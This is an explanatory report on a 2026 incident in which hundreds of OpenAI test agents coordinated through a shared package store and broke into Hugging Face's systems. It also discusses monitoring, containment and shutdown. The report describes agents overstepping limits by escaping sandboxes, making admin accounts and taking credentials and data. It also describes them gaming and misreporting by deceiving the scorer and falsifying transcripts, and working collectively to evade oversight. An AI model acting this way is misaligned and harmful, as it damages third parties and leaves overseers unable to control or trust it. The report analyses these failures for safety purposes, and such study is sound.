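# Large populations of interacting AI agents, and whether monitoring would have prevented loss of control

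## AI agents, monitoring and control: the basic terms

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as writing software or searching for security flaws, with little human direction. In July 2026 about 700 agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. This section defines the terms needed to discuss whether watching the agents would have been enough to stop them, partly because "watching" and "stopping" can each mean several things.

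### Agents, runs and sandboxes

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. On its own, the model only produces text. A surrounding program runs any commands in that text on a computer and returns the results to the model, which then writes its next step. The loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or reaches its limit on time or text. The tools determine what the agent can do. In its technical report on the July events, OpenAI lists a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install software, though the selection varied by type of task.

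A run is one agent's work on one task, from launch to end. The same model can power thousands of runs at once, each with its own task and no built-in information about the others. When a company counts its agents, it is usually counting runs in progress.

Runs normally take place in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate an agent from other systems and the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the model's actions and restrict what code it can run and what effects that code can have outside. For some tasks, OpenAI also disables internet access. Each run had its own container (a sealed-off portion of a computer), so two agents working on the same task at the same time had no intended way of knowing about each other.

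OpenAI sometimes wants agents to cooperate. In a fraction of cases, it switches on a collaboration tool that lets an agent launch a small number of helpers, give them parts of its task and exchange messages with them. The agents in the July tests were supposed to work alone.

A completely sealed sandbox would be of limited use for programming, because many ordinary tasks require an agent to download packages, which are ready-made pieces of software. OpenAI therefore ran a package store, a commercial product called Artifactory, on its own machines. Agents fetched packages from the store, which fetched them from the public internet. OpenAI had sensible reasons for this arrangement, which reduced direct contact between sandboxes and the outside world and made the research environment more reliable.

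The package store is an example of a shared service, meaning software that many sandboxes may use, and it connects sandboxes that are otherwise separate. Many runs logged in to OpenAI's store with the same credentials, and the store did not keep one user's activity apart from another's. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, agents could therefore notice other agents installing packages before any of them had tried to communicate. Similarly, people who work in separate locked rooms but share a supply cupboard can see what others have taken, and may eventually leave notes there.

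### What a transcript and a chain of thought record

A run's transcript records the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results in order. The reasoning is called the chain of thought, and the model writes it before acting. Current models work through problems in writing, so a plan often appears in the chain of thought before the agent carries it out.

An agent's chain of thought is unusually valuable to a supervisor. A list of commands can show that an agent copied a file, but it usually does not show whether the agent had doubts about copying it. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software package without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and put it into its answer. In its chain of thought, it questioned whether this was allowed, then dismissed the question: "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." ("Exfiltrated"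 means smuggled out.)

A model may not write down everything that influences its behaviour. This was less of a problem in the July runs than it could have been, because OpenAI found that the agents were highly explicit even about their attempts to deceive the program that graded them. It is unclear how far later models will remain this open.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is the automated reading of agents' reasoning and actions to alert people to signs of misconduct. It has to be automated because agents produce so much text. The independent investigators of the July incident, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to examine. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

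### Containment, monitoring and shutdown

Containment is one of three safeguards that discussions of AI safety often treat as if they were one. It limits what an agent can reach. A locked medicine cabinet, for example, protects a child whether or not an adult is in the room, but only until the child finds the key. For agents, containment consists of the sandbox, the disabled internet connection and the limits on what each login permits.

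Monitoring lets people see what AI agents are doing, but someone still has to intervene when something goes wrong. One form is conventional security software, which looks for odd traffic on a network or odd use of a login. It may detect that a program is making strange requests without showing why. Another form is chain-of-thought monitoring, which examines the agent's own account of what it is trying to do.

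Shutdown concerns what people can stop. It works only if someone triggers it and the agents' activity actually ends. The second condition can be hard to meet with software agents, because an agent may have created accounts or started programs elsewhere that outlast its run. When OpenAI's staff responded to the July incident, they ended the test runs, but they also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made and disabled 311 sections of the package store that agents had been using to exchange messages.

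People easily confuse monitoring and control because a good safety system combines them. After the incident, OpenAI adopted a rule that staff who receive one of its most severe monitoring alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Without the rule, or the authority to apply it, the alert would inform staff but not stop the activity. Some monitors inspect each action before the computer executes it and can block it, so they also provide some containment.

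The safeguards can also fail separately. An agent might escape its sandbox while a working monitor records the escape, or a monitor might alert an engineer who sees no reason to intervene. So monitoring would have stopped a group of agents only if the monitor was running on those agents and flagged the right behaviour early enough, a person understood the alert and was allowed to act on it, and the order to stop then worked. People who agree about how good the monitor was can still disagree about whether the other conditions were met.

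OpenAI's plan for preventing a repeat has four parts: containment, monitoring, incident response (which covers decisions about shutdown) and alignment. Alignment means shaping a model, mainly through training, so that it does what its developers intend. Unlike the other safeguards, it works directly on the agent's behaviour, and if an agent were perfectly aligned, the others would rarely be needed.

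A loss of containment occurs when agents reach systems they were meant to be kept from. Loss of control is a stronger claim. Definitions differ, but it roughly means that AI systems are operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

### Reward hacking

Agents can go beyond their task without any hostile purpose. Much unwanted behaviour comes from how developers train and test them.

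In reinforcement learning, the training method behind most current agents, a model attempts many tasks and an automated scorer decides whether each attempt passes. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour led to a passing score. But the scorer can check only observable signs of success, so training also strengthens behaviour that produces those signs without doing the work. Reward hacking is getting a passing score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

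OpenAI's standard illustration comes from a boat-racing game that it used in research about a decade ago. The designers wanted the program to finish the course. The program's only measure of success was the reward it earned by collecting targets along the way, and it learned to score very well by collecting the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

Language-model agents have more ways to hack their rewards than a game-playing boat does. Most of the reward hacks that OpenAI sees are still simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website or in the saved history of a piece of code, but it reports that they have become more complex as models have become more capable. Legitimate and illegitimate shortcuts are also hard to tell apart, because good engineers look for shortcuts too, and OpenAI acknowledges that it sometimes wants an agent to find hidden efficiencies.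 The training process has to separate clever solutions from illegitimate ones across an enormous number of tasks, and it will sometimes reward the wrong ones.

The habit of reward hacking can then carry over from training into testing. Tests such as ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, are meant to measure a model, but the model still has whatever tendencies its training strengthened. If getting into another company's computers seems to be the quickest way to pass, a reward-hacking agent has a reason to do it even without any wish to harm that company.

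### How many agents laboratories run

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave unusually specific details about its own use of agents in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, puts the number at over 30,000 and attributes it to the company as a whole. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, agrees with Mint that the number covers a single platform. If so, the company-wide total could be higher.

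METR reports that the OpenAI ExploitGym experiments that began on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents, built on several different models. This figure counts launches over several days, whereas Anthropic's counts the agents running at one time, so the two do not show which company runs more agents. They do show that tens of thousands is now a normal scale, both for everyday research and for a single series of tests.

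About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an improvised message board to coordinate. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, that is no more than 6 per cent of the agents launched. Press accounts have sometimes confused the number that used the board with the smaller number that took part in the attack. CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm"*, reports that roughly 1,200 agents carried out the hack, but METR counts about 700.

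Monitoring at this scale is largely automated. Anthropic says that an online monitor checks every action by the agents on its platform before execution, usually within seconds. It analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A second system examines activity afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person.

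According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. If that rate and the weekly total describe the same material, the system processes between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and people look at about one in every one or two million. That may be enough, since most of the transcripts presumably concern routine engineering and reading them would be of little use. But the flag rate would be low whether the agents behaved well or the monitor missed things, and the published figures, which are Anthropic's own, are not enough to determine which is the case.

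### Why a population differs from one agent repeated

In this report, a population is many agents that run at the same time and can affect one another, whether or not anyone planned it. The ability to affect one another is the important condition, because it allows failures to build on each other. Running thirty thousand agents without it may produce many failures, but it only samples one agent's behaviour thirty thousand times.

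When agents can share what they find, a discovery that few would make alone can spread to all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap in its sandbox. Among 1,000 isolated agents, the expected number that find it is 1, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. If the agents share a message board that everyone reads, the chance that somebody finds the gap is still 63 per cent, but all 1,000 then learn of it. The expected number of agents that can get out rises from 1 to about 630, although no individual agent has become more capable. A developer who tests agents one at a time may find that 999 in 1,000 stay inside, but this doesn't measure how many could get out when they share discoveries.

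Agents in a population can also divide work. METR found that the July agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to produce information for the others. An isolated agent trying to pass its own test has no reason to take that risk.

Dividing work among agents also makes monitoring harder. If one agent gathers information, another writes a program and a third runs it, each transcript may look fairly harmless to a monitor that reads it separately. This is a concern about groups of agents in general more than a description of what happened in July, when many individual transcripts contained openly incriminating reasoning. Anthropic seems to take the concern seriously. Mint reports that the company designed its monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually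 across several agents.

Finally, agents can leave material behind for later runs. An agent's sandbox may disappear when its run ends, but anything it wrote to a shared service stays until someone removes it. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents built on a different internal model in a separate test run found material that earlier agents had left in the package store. They used it to gain administrator access to the store without repeating the original break-in. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this unless someone had also removed what they had stored. OpenAI later removed the package store from that research environment.

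## What the agents did in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes in the company's package store for about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and a team of outside investigators have each published an account of what followed. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence, but differ on when the agents' main message board began, how many Hugging Face credentials the agents found, and what the agents wanted.

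### Notes in the package store, April to early July

According to OpenAI, agents first wrote a file to the package store on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents, but had no internet connection to open them. It tried and failed to make the package store fetch the documents, and left a file in the store in the process. Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note asking for a copy.

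Other agents began finding such notes on 13 May and added their own, which their shared login let them do without a security flaw. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly with information from the notes. On the same day, agents in a separate research project, which had some web access, found six Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack.

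On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym exploited another flaw and gained administrator access to the store. They created administrator accounts and by 29 June were running their own commands on it. Their traffic overloaded the store, which broke down late on 4 July. OpenAI brought a rebuilt store online on 6 July and says the rebuild erased the old messages. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents soon started again. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model, the internal model, which had been in training while the earlier message board was in use.

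### 8 and 9 July: a message board and a mistaken belief

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't let anyone in. The test's creators put the impossible share at roughly 30 to 40 per cent. OpenAI instead counts the tasks that no model has ever solved, which make up 198 of the 898, or 22 per cent. These unsolved tasks accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

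The first transcripts in METR's collection begin at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt store. By 17:00 some agents were exchanging messages in one part of the store, and at 23:00 an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 opened what became the main board. It had concluded that its task was impossible. It had also noticed that other agents could see the folders it created in the store, so it asked for ideas in a folder's name.

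OpenAI puts the first message on the new board at 16:01, about seven hours earlier than METR does. According to METR, PHASEONE10841 discovered that it could create folders seven hours before it used one to send a message, so OpenAI's entry could refer to an early test folder.

Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. One of them wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board."

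Within the first hour, an agent suggested that ExploitGym generated its flags with a formula that agents could reconstruct from public information. Another agent later retrieved the real flag from its own target and confirmed that the formula gave the same result. Agents could then work out the correct answer to any task without breaking into anything.

The agents had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts. They expected it to fail any agent that had obtained its flag without using the intended flaw, so they spent days trying to deceive it instead of just submitting the flags they had worked out. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and METR concludes that the agents could have achieved perfect scores by submitting those flags.

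Agents called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen a flag they had not earned, because they thought this would count against them even if they later staged a convincing break-in. On the morning of 9 July, a new agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much longer time limit took over PHASEONE10841's notes and began assigning work to others. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, while others looked for ways to alter their transcripts or interfere with the scorer. They made partial progress on each, but METR did not find that they had a working general method by 13 July.

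Two other events on 9 July led up to the attack. Agents broke into a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company, and left open to the internet. This gave them easier access to the web and a base outside OpenAI. At about 08:00, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face, which contained records of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a very similar test. It asked the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials.

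### 10 and 11 July: from exposed credentials to Hugging Face's servers

At about 09:40 on 10 July, agent 38148c found working credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, all with read and write access to Hugging Face. METR mentions only two. In its reasoning, the agent referred to "multiple accounts", which fits either number.

The agents spent the rest of that day trying to open accounts, apparently without success, and requesting permission to see private datasets. A few requests succeeded, others received no answer, and Hugging Face's systems rejected some agents as bots.

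Early on 11 July the same agent found a way around the permissions. At 04:35 it uploaded a dataset file designed to make Hugging Face's computers reveal information about themselves, and at 04:38 one of them did. By 05:04 the board contained working credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its public service.

Until then, only about a fifth of the agents on the board had been working on Hugging Face. After another agent repeated the technique and posted instructions, hundreds abandoned other projects to join in. METR found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents established on the board at this stage took part, although some may have only briefly.

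At 16:07 an agent called JAN183411 made one of Hugging Face's computers run a command. This let agents operate inside the company's systems, when before they could only extract information from them. JAN183411 and a few others began directing the work, and another agent wrote a program for sending instructions to several machines the agents had taken over. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of computers managed together.

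Hugging Face's reconstruction of the whole campaign, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The company could recover only these actions, largely from logs in an outside sandbox that the agents had used. Of these, 7,677 (44 per cent) took place on 11 July, according to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

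### 12 and 13 July: many runs end, but the attack continues

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time. All eleven agents that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR could not establish why the agents stopped. They came from batches that started at different times, and METR did not see them discussing a moment when many would reach their limits, so it suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs. It did not examine the last part of each transcript to confirm this.

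Activity on the board fell sharply, but some of the most serious intrusions happened afterwards. Later on 12 July the remaining agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's production databases and downloaded a large private file of CyberGym data. At 22:59 they connected the Modal sandbox to Hugging Face's internal network, and at 00:50 on 13 July they copied private source code. By noze's count, 12 July was the second-busiest day of the campaign, with 3,892 actions. Losing every main coordinator had weakened the attack, but the remaining agents had the credentials and shared tools they needed to continue.

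Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It also contacted Modal, which led to the agents losing the sandbox they had used as a base. Some agents didn't seem to realise that anyone had intervened. One received an error from a service, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another reported to the board that a Hugging Face credential no longer worked.

Hugging Face estimated that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems, as quoted by the forum user skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. This is consistent with the company's reconstruction, in which 58 hours passed between the first disclosure of data and the last action. The longer period of four and a half days includes the preparations.

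Agents also kept attacking OpenAI's own package store. They regained administrator access to it at 08:46 on 13 July and remained active on OpenAI's systems until 19 July.

### The number of agents and the models behind them

By the end of 13 July, the roughly 1,200 agents on the main board had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. METR identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus a few thousand items it could not fully classify. The store held 1.2 million entries from this traffic because agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Counting entries would therefore greatly exaggerate how much the agents communicated.

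The figure of about 700 attackers is less exact. It comes from an AI model's search of the transcripts, which counted agents even if they only prepared for a break-in, for example by looking for exposed Hugging Face credentials.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's publicly available model. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards, including the filters meant to block dangerous cyber activity.

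GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model, played a smaller but still substantial part. One of its agents repeated the technique for running commands on a second Hugging Face machine, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. A search for users of the board found 1,196 transcripts, of which 122, or about 10 per cent, came from Sol. If the 5 per cent figure also counts agents, Sol's agents joined the attack about half as often as their share of these transcripts would suggest.

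### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Early reports described the attack as an attempt to steal an answer key. OpenAI's report still mostly supports that explanation, describing agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR disagrees with that emphasis, because the agents could already work out the flags and many had decided that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They mainly lacked information about how runs were scored, and they hoped to find it in records of earlier tests stored on Hugging Face.

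METR asked AI agents to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack between about 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July. Using labels that could overlap, they labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. When they had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent.

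METR did not check these labels closely, and the two motives are hard to separate because a transcript of a successful run might contain a solution and also show how the scorer had treated it. The evidence suggests that the agents were mainly interested in the scorer, but they may also have wanted answers.

Some agents had a less plausible theory that Hugging Face's computers might be hosting the programs they were supposed to break into. METR couldn't determine where this idea came from. The agent that had taken over PHASEONE10841's work sent others to look for a connection, and seems to have lost interest when they found none.

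Others had no definite plan. JAN183411 reasoned that old logs might contain something new even if every other approach failed, and that it had plenty of capacity left to help. The agents generally knew that none of this was part of the test. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. The transcript check did not exist, so nothing on Hugging Face's servers could have shown them how to pass it.

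### What the agents reached and what they left unharmed

OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of the production machines that process datasets for Hugging Face and took full control of at least one. They obtained credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network, code repositories and messaging system. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some data from private datasets.

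Agents briefly put some of this material in public places. To move one private archive, they encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset. They also altered a private code repository and submitted a draft change, but nobody merged that change into Hugging Face's software or released it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on its site). The company also checked the software it distributes and found it clean. Other people download and run these materials, so a malicious change could have spread far beyond Hugging Face. The company was still assessing whether the agents had reached customer or partner data, and did not yet know which model had powered the attack.

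The agents could have done more harm. One noticed that a key it held would let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided on ethical grounds not to do either, but continued to take part in the attack. Most of the agents were looking for information, and destroying the systems that held it would not have helped them. By 12 July, the agents' aims were probably limiting the damage more than Hugging Face's defences were.

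Outside Hugging Face, the agents used the Modal customer's sandbox and another person's account at a storage service that OpenAI does not name. Modal confirmed that its platform remained secure, and OpenAI found no evidence of damage to the storage service beyond the use of that account. OpenAI also reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

### How the outside investigators worked

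OpenAI investigated the incident itself and hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to check key findings. It also invited in two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days on site over three visits between late July and mid-August. METR accepted no payment, although OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of model access for the analysis.

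The repeat visits greatly improved the evidence. On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 285 selected transcripts. A later check suggested that these covered only around 30 per cent of the relevant activity. On the third visit, it provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. Together, the roughly 1,300 transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of what agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July. METR therefore based its account of those days on a nearly complete record, but its account of June relies on a single transcript.

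The record still had weaknesses. Agents had falsified results in at least 96 transcripts, although every case METR found was a small and obvious test. The AI agents that did most of the transcript reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. METR found no instance of Sol lying about what it read, but warns that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying and may have made their behaviour look better than it was. The investigators could not question the internal model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

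OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed seven questions with the investigators. It could also remove non-public information from their report. METR states that the report indicates any removals important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some decisions about wording and redactions. It stands by its findings.

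METR and OpenAI both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI had drawn on METR's work, but METR had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims. This helps explain why the two reports still give different times and counts. The seven questions covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, so most of the evidence about its monitoring comes from OpenAI.

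## How agents given separate tasks came to act together

Nobody designed the July agents to work as a group, and neither investigation describes an agent that set out to form a group. Each agent started alone on its own task, and many of those that reached the message board had tasks that no model had ever completed. They looked for other ways to pass, tried the package store, found traces of other agents there and realised that they all faced the same obstacle. They began dividing up work only after that. An agent trying hard to pass its own test might take most of these steps without caring about other agents. The later steps, in which some agents gave up their own chances to help the group, need more explanation.

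### From a blocked task to a message board

PHASEONE10841, the agent that opened the main board, had to exploit a particular bug in its target program. The program throws away the bug's output before any other part of the code uses it, so the agent could never have used the bug to retrieve the flag. METR found that the agent first explored the package store in the hope that it would hold useful code or leak information, and created folders there to test whether they would help it cheat. Only after it decided that its task was impossible did it see another use for them: "Could communicate via cache names!" (The cache is where the store keeps copies of packages.)

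Agents working on ExploitGym tasks tend to turn to a service like the package store. The tasks concern flaws in existing software, so an agent that gets stuck often considers downloading a different version of the software or looking online for instructions. These agents had no internet connection, so the package store was one of the few places they could still look.

An agent can start communicating with other agents without meaning to. OpenAI found that during training, agents often wrote notes into shared systems as a memory aid or to test how the system worked. Some agents that came across these notes inferred that other agents were present and that they could use the service to collaborate. The file that the agent with the impossible spreadsheet left behind in May was a similar accidental trace.

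Once one agent had written a deliberate message, others found it easy to reply. Agents seemed to understand very terse messages at once, including some that METR thought would be hard to follow without more context. This suggests that they shared a lot of unstated context, because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. They also began their messages with "zz". The tool they used to read the folder listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so newcomers saw the messages first.

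### Why unsolved tasks dominated the board

Agents with solvable tasks had less reason to go through any of this. By OpenAI's count, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the board, and the other 700 made up 7 per cent. Dividing each share by the number of tasks behind it gives the relative chance that a task came up:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed on the board as one that some model had solved. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most about 213 tasks, because 198 is 93 per cent of 213. About 1,200 agents used the board, so many of them probably shared a task with another agent there. This fits METR's observation that agents with identical tasks found each other and formed what they called "exact task teams".

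The creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the 898 tasks, or roughly 270 to 360, are impossible, but models have solved all except 198. If the estimate is right, models have passed at least 70 of the supposedly impossible tasks. The estimate may be too high, or some models may have captured the flag through a flaw other than the intended one. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those solutions because it didn't check the route. Either way, OpenAI gave a substantial share of its agents tasks that they had almost no prospect of completing honestly.

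OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they had a higher reasoning effort, which is the amount of thinking they could do before reaching their limit. It had given some agents far larger allowances than its public products offer, to measure the most its models could achieve. The agents rarely gave up, and they used forbidden methods more often the longer they worked.

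These two effects probably reinforced each other. An agent that solves its task stops, while an agent that is stuck and has a large allowance keeps looking. After several hours, a growing proportion of the agents still running would have had no legitimate way to pass. The board's members came from this group, so a developer could not have predicted their behaviour well from the average behaviour of all the agents launched.

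### How a rare act becomes likely

Even if any one agent is very unlikely to leave a note for strangers, it may be almost certain that some agent in a large population will. Suppose that an agent leaves a note in one run out of 5,000. The chance of at least one note in *n* runs is then 1 − (4,999/5,000)^*n*. This is about 2 per cent for 100 runs and about 98 per cent for 20,000 runs, in which the expected number of notes is four.

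A developer who tried 100 runs first would therefore probably see no notes, conclude that agents don't contact each other, and then launch a population in which at least one agent would almost certainly leave a note. One note is enough to start a conversation because it stays in the shared service after its author's run ends. After that, how readily agents reply matters much more than how rarely they start conversations, and the July agents replied very readily.

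Nobody has published how often agents leave notes, but boards started often enough to suggest that the July one was not an isolated event. One board formed in May, and OpenAI records that agents exchanged messages on a second copy of the package store on 17 June. On 8 July, PHASEONE10841 opened the main board without knowing that other agents had started a smaller one about five hours earlier. These cases were not fully independent, because the internal model's training had overlapped with the use of the first board and may have taught the model the idea.

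OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that depended on a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. That description may fit a typical run, but it is less convincing for a series of tests with tens of thousands of runs, in which hundreds or thousands of agents would meet the first two conditions and only one had to send the first message.

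### A problem they all shared

A stuck agent that finds other agents has a reason to ask them for help, but that does not explain why hundreds of agents with different tasks would join the same projects. At first, they mostly did not join them. METR found that on the first evening many messages were questions and requests, and much of the work was on genuine solutions to ExploitGym tasks. By 10 July, most messages were about fooling the scorer.

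The change makes sense given how useful each kind of discovery was to other agents. A way to break into one program didn't help an agent that had to break into a different one. But the agents believed the same scorer would judge them all, so a general way to deceive it would help any agent with an impossible task.

The agents expected a strict scorer partly because of the paper on ExploitGym. Their instructions also restricted them to the intended flaw and included a claim that they would fail if they used another approach. Most of the agents ran on the same model and had read the same material, so they made the same mistake about the scorer. Agents then helped to preserve the mistake by warning newcomers on the board not to look at the flags that others had worked out.

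The simplest way to discover the mistake would have been for an agent to submit one of those flags and tell the others whether it passed. But an agent's run normally ended when it submitted, so it could not report the result. Some agents left behind small programs to report to the board during scoring. METR found none that reported a pass or a fail, though it could not establish how the last attempt ended. Although the agents could share technical discoveries very quickly, they did not correct a mistake that they all made.

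### How the agents organised themselves

The agent that took over PHASEONE10841's notes did the most to turn conversation into organised work. It described the board as having "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent by 11 July, as its activity declined and other coordinators emerged around the Hugging Face attack.

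The coordinator's influence went further than these shares suggest, because agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent. "Coordinator" is a better word for it than "commander", because other agents sent about four-fifths of the assignments even when it was busiest, and it could not make any agent accept one.

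Agents also invented rules for working together. An agent could claim ownership of a shared file, tell others to hold off while it worked, or ask whether anyone wanted to veto a plan. METR counted about 3,800 messages of this kind among the roughly 63,000 posted to the board between 7 and 13 July.

Personal mailboxes show how such a convention could spread without anyone imposing it. On 9 July an agent created a folder for messages addressed to it and announced this on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later a different agent, which found the main listing too crowded, seems to have had the same idea independently. Its mailbox received messages, and some agents copied it after seeing that it worked. By the end of 13 July METR had counted about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes.

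### Recruiters and volunteers

Some experiments required an agent to put its own task at risk. For example, one agent had to disable its own target program to find out whether the testing system would replace it with an easier version that the agents had prepared. If no replacement arrived, that agent would almost certainly fail its task.

The main coordinator often dealt with this by appointing recruiters, long-running agents that searched for others with little of their allowance left and persuaded them to take the risk. METR found that recruiters sometimes applied considerable pressure. An agent called KAM1196A had promised to take part in one experiment, reasoning that "We should obey collective", but then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it had nothing to lose, since it had already seen its flag, and that the result could save hundreds of others, adding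 "Please honor commit." KAM1196A weighed its reluctance against fairness and the value to others and decided to go ahead, although METR could not confirm that it did.

The agents that appeared to sacrifice themselves often had little to lose. Those that considered themselves "poisoned" expected to fail anyway, and others were about to run out of time. One recruit with a very large allowance left hesitated because ending its run early would waste it. Other agents urged it to go on, and it decided that its own chances might already be close to zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational."

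Agents could also decide that helping was not worth the risk. The agent that first proposed leaving programs behind to report on the scorer prepared an ambitious one for its own submission. It then estimated that the program had at least a 10 per cent chance of ruining its result, and perhaps more than 20 per cent, for a small possible benefit. It deleted the program minutes before submitting.

Some volunteers lost their runs. In one early experiment, an agent agreed to try something that might restart its container or crash it for good. It announced the attempt and never reported back, and within about ten minutes other agents were telling everyone not to repeat it. METR's transcript of that agent ends right after the experiment. The sacrifices occasionally produced something useful. On 11 July, several agents helped a recruit prepare a program. After the recruit had submitted, the program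 sent the board the beginning of the command used to run the scorer.

### Where coordination failed

Agents sometimes followed their rules carefully, which can make all this look like the work of a disciplined organisation. When one agent's file disappeared and the agent stopped replying, a teammate that had a copy looked up how the group had handled an earlier case. The teammate then announced a countdown and replaced the file only after nobody objected, and the owner later thanked it.

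At other times the rules were little more than a formality. One agent announced a riskier plan, said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, allowed about 40 seconds for replies, and received none. Another agent found that someone had changed files it had asked everyone to leave alone, and reacted with alarm to what it called, in METR's paraphrase, a reckless or malign intervention.

The board could spread bad guesses as efficiently as good discoveries. Agents wanted to predict when their containers would restart, since a restart might bring in a changed target program or wipe recent records. One agent noticed similar gaps between two waves of restarts, predicted when a third would come and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but no wave came at that time.

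Names were unreliable too, because anyone could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents responded by adopting digital signatures, which let a reader check that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages. But at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

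METR found it hard to judge how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much just distracted them. The population still did serious damage with rules that worked only some of the time.

### Joining the attack, and declining to

Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that METR classes as established members joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Agents that reached the board during the attack also joined quickly.

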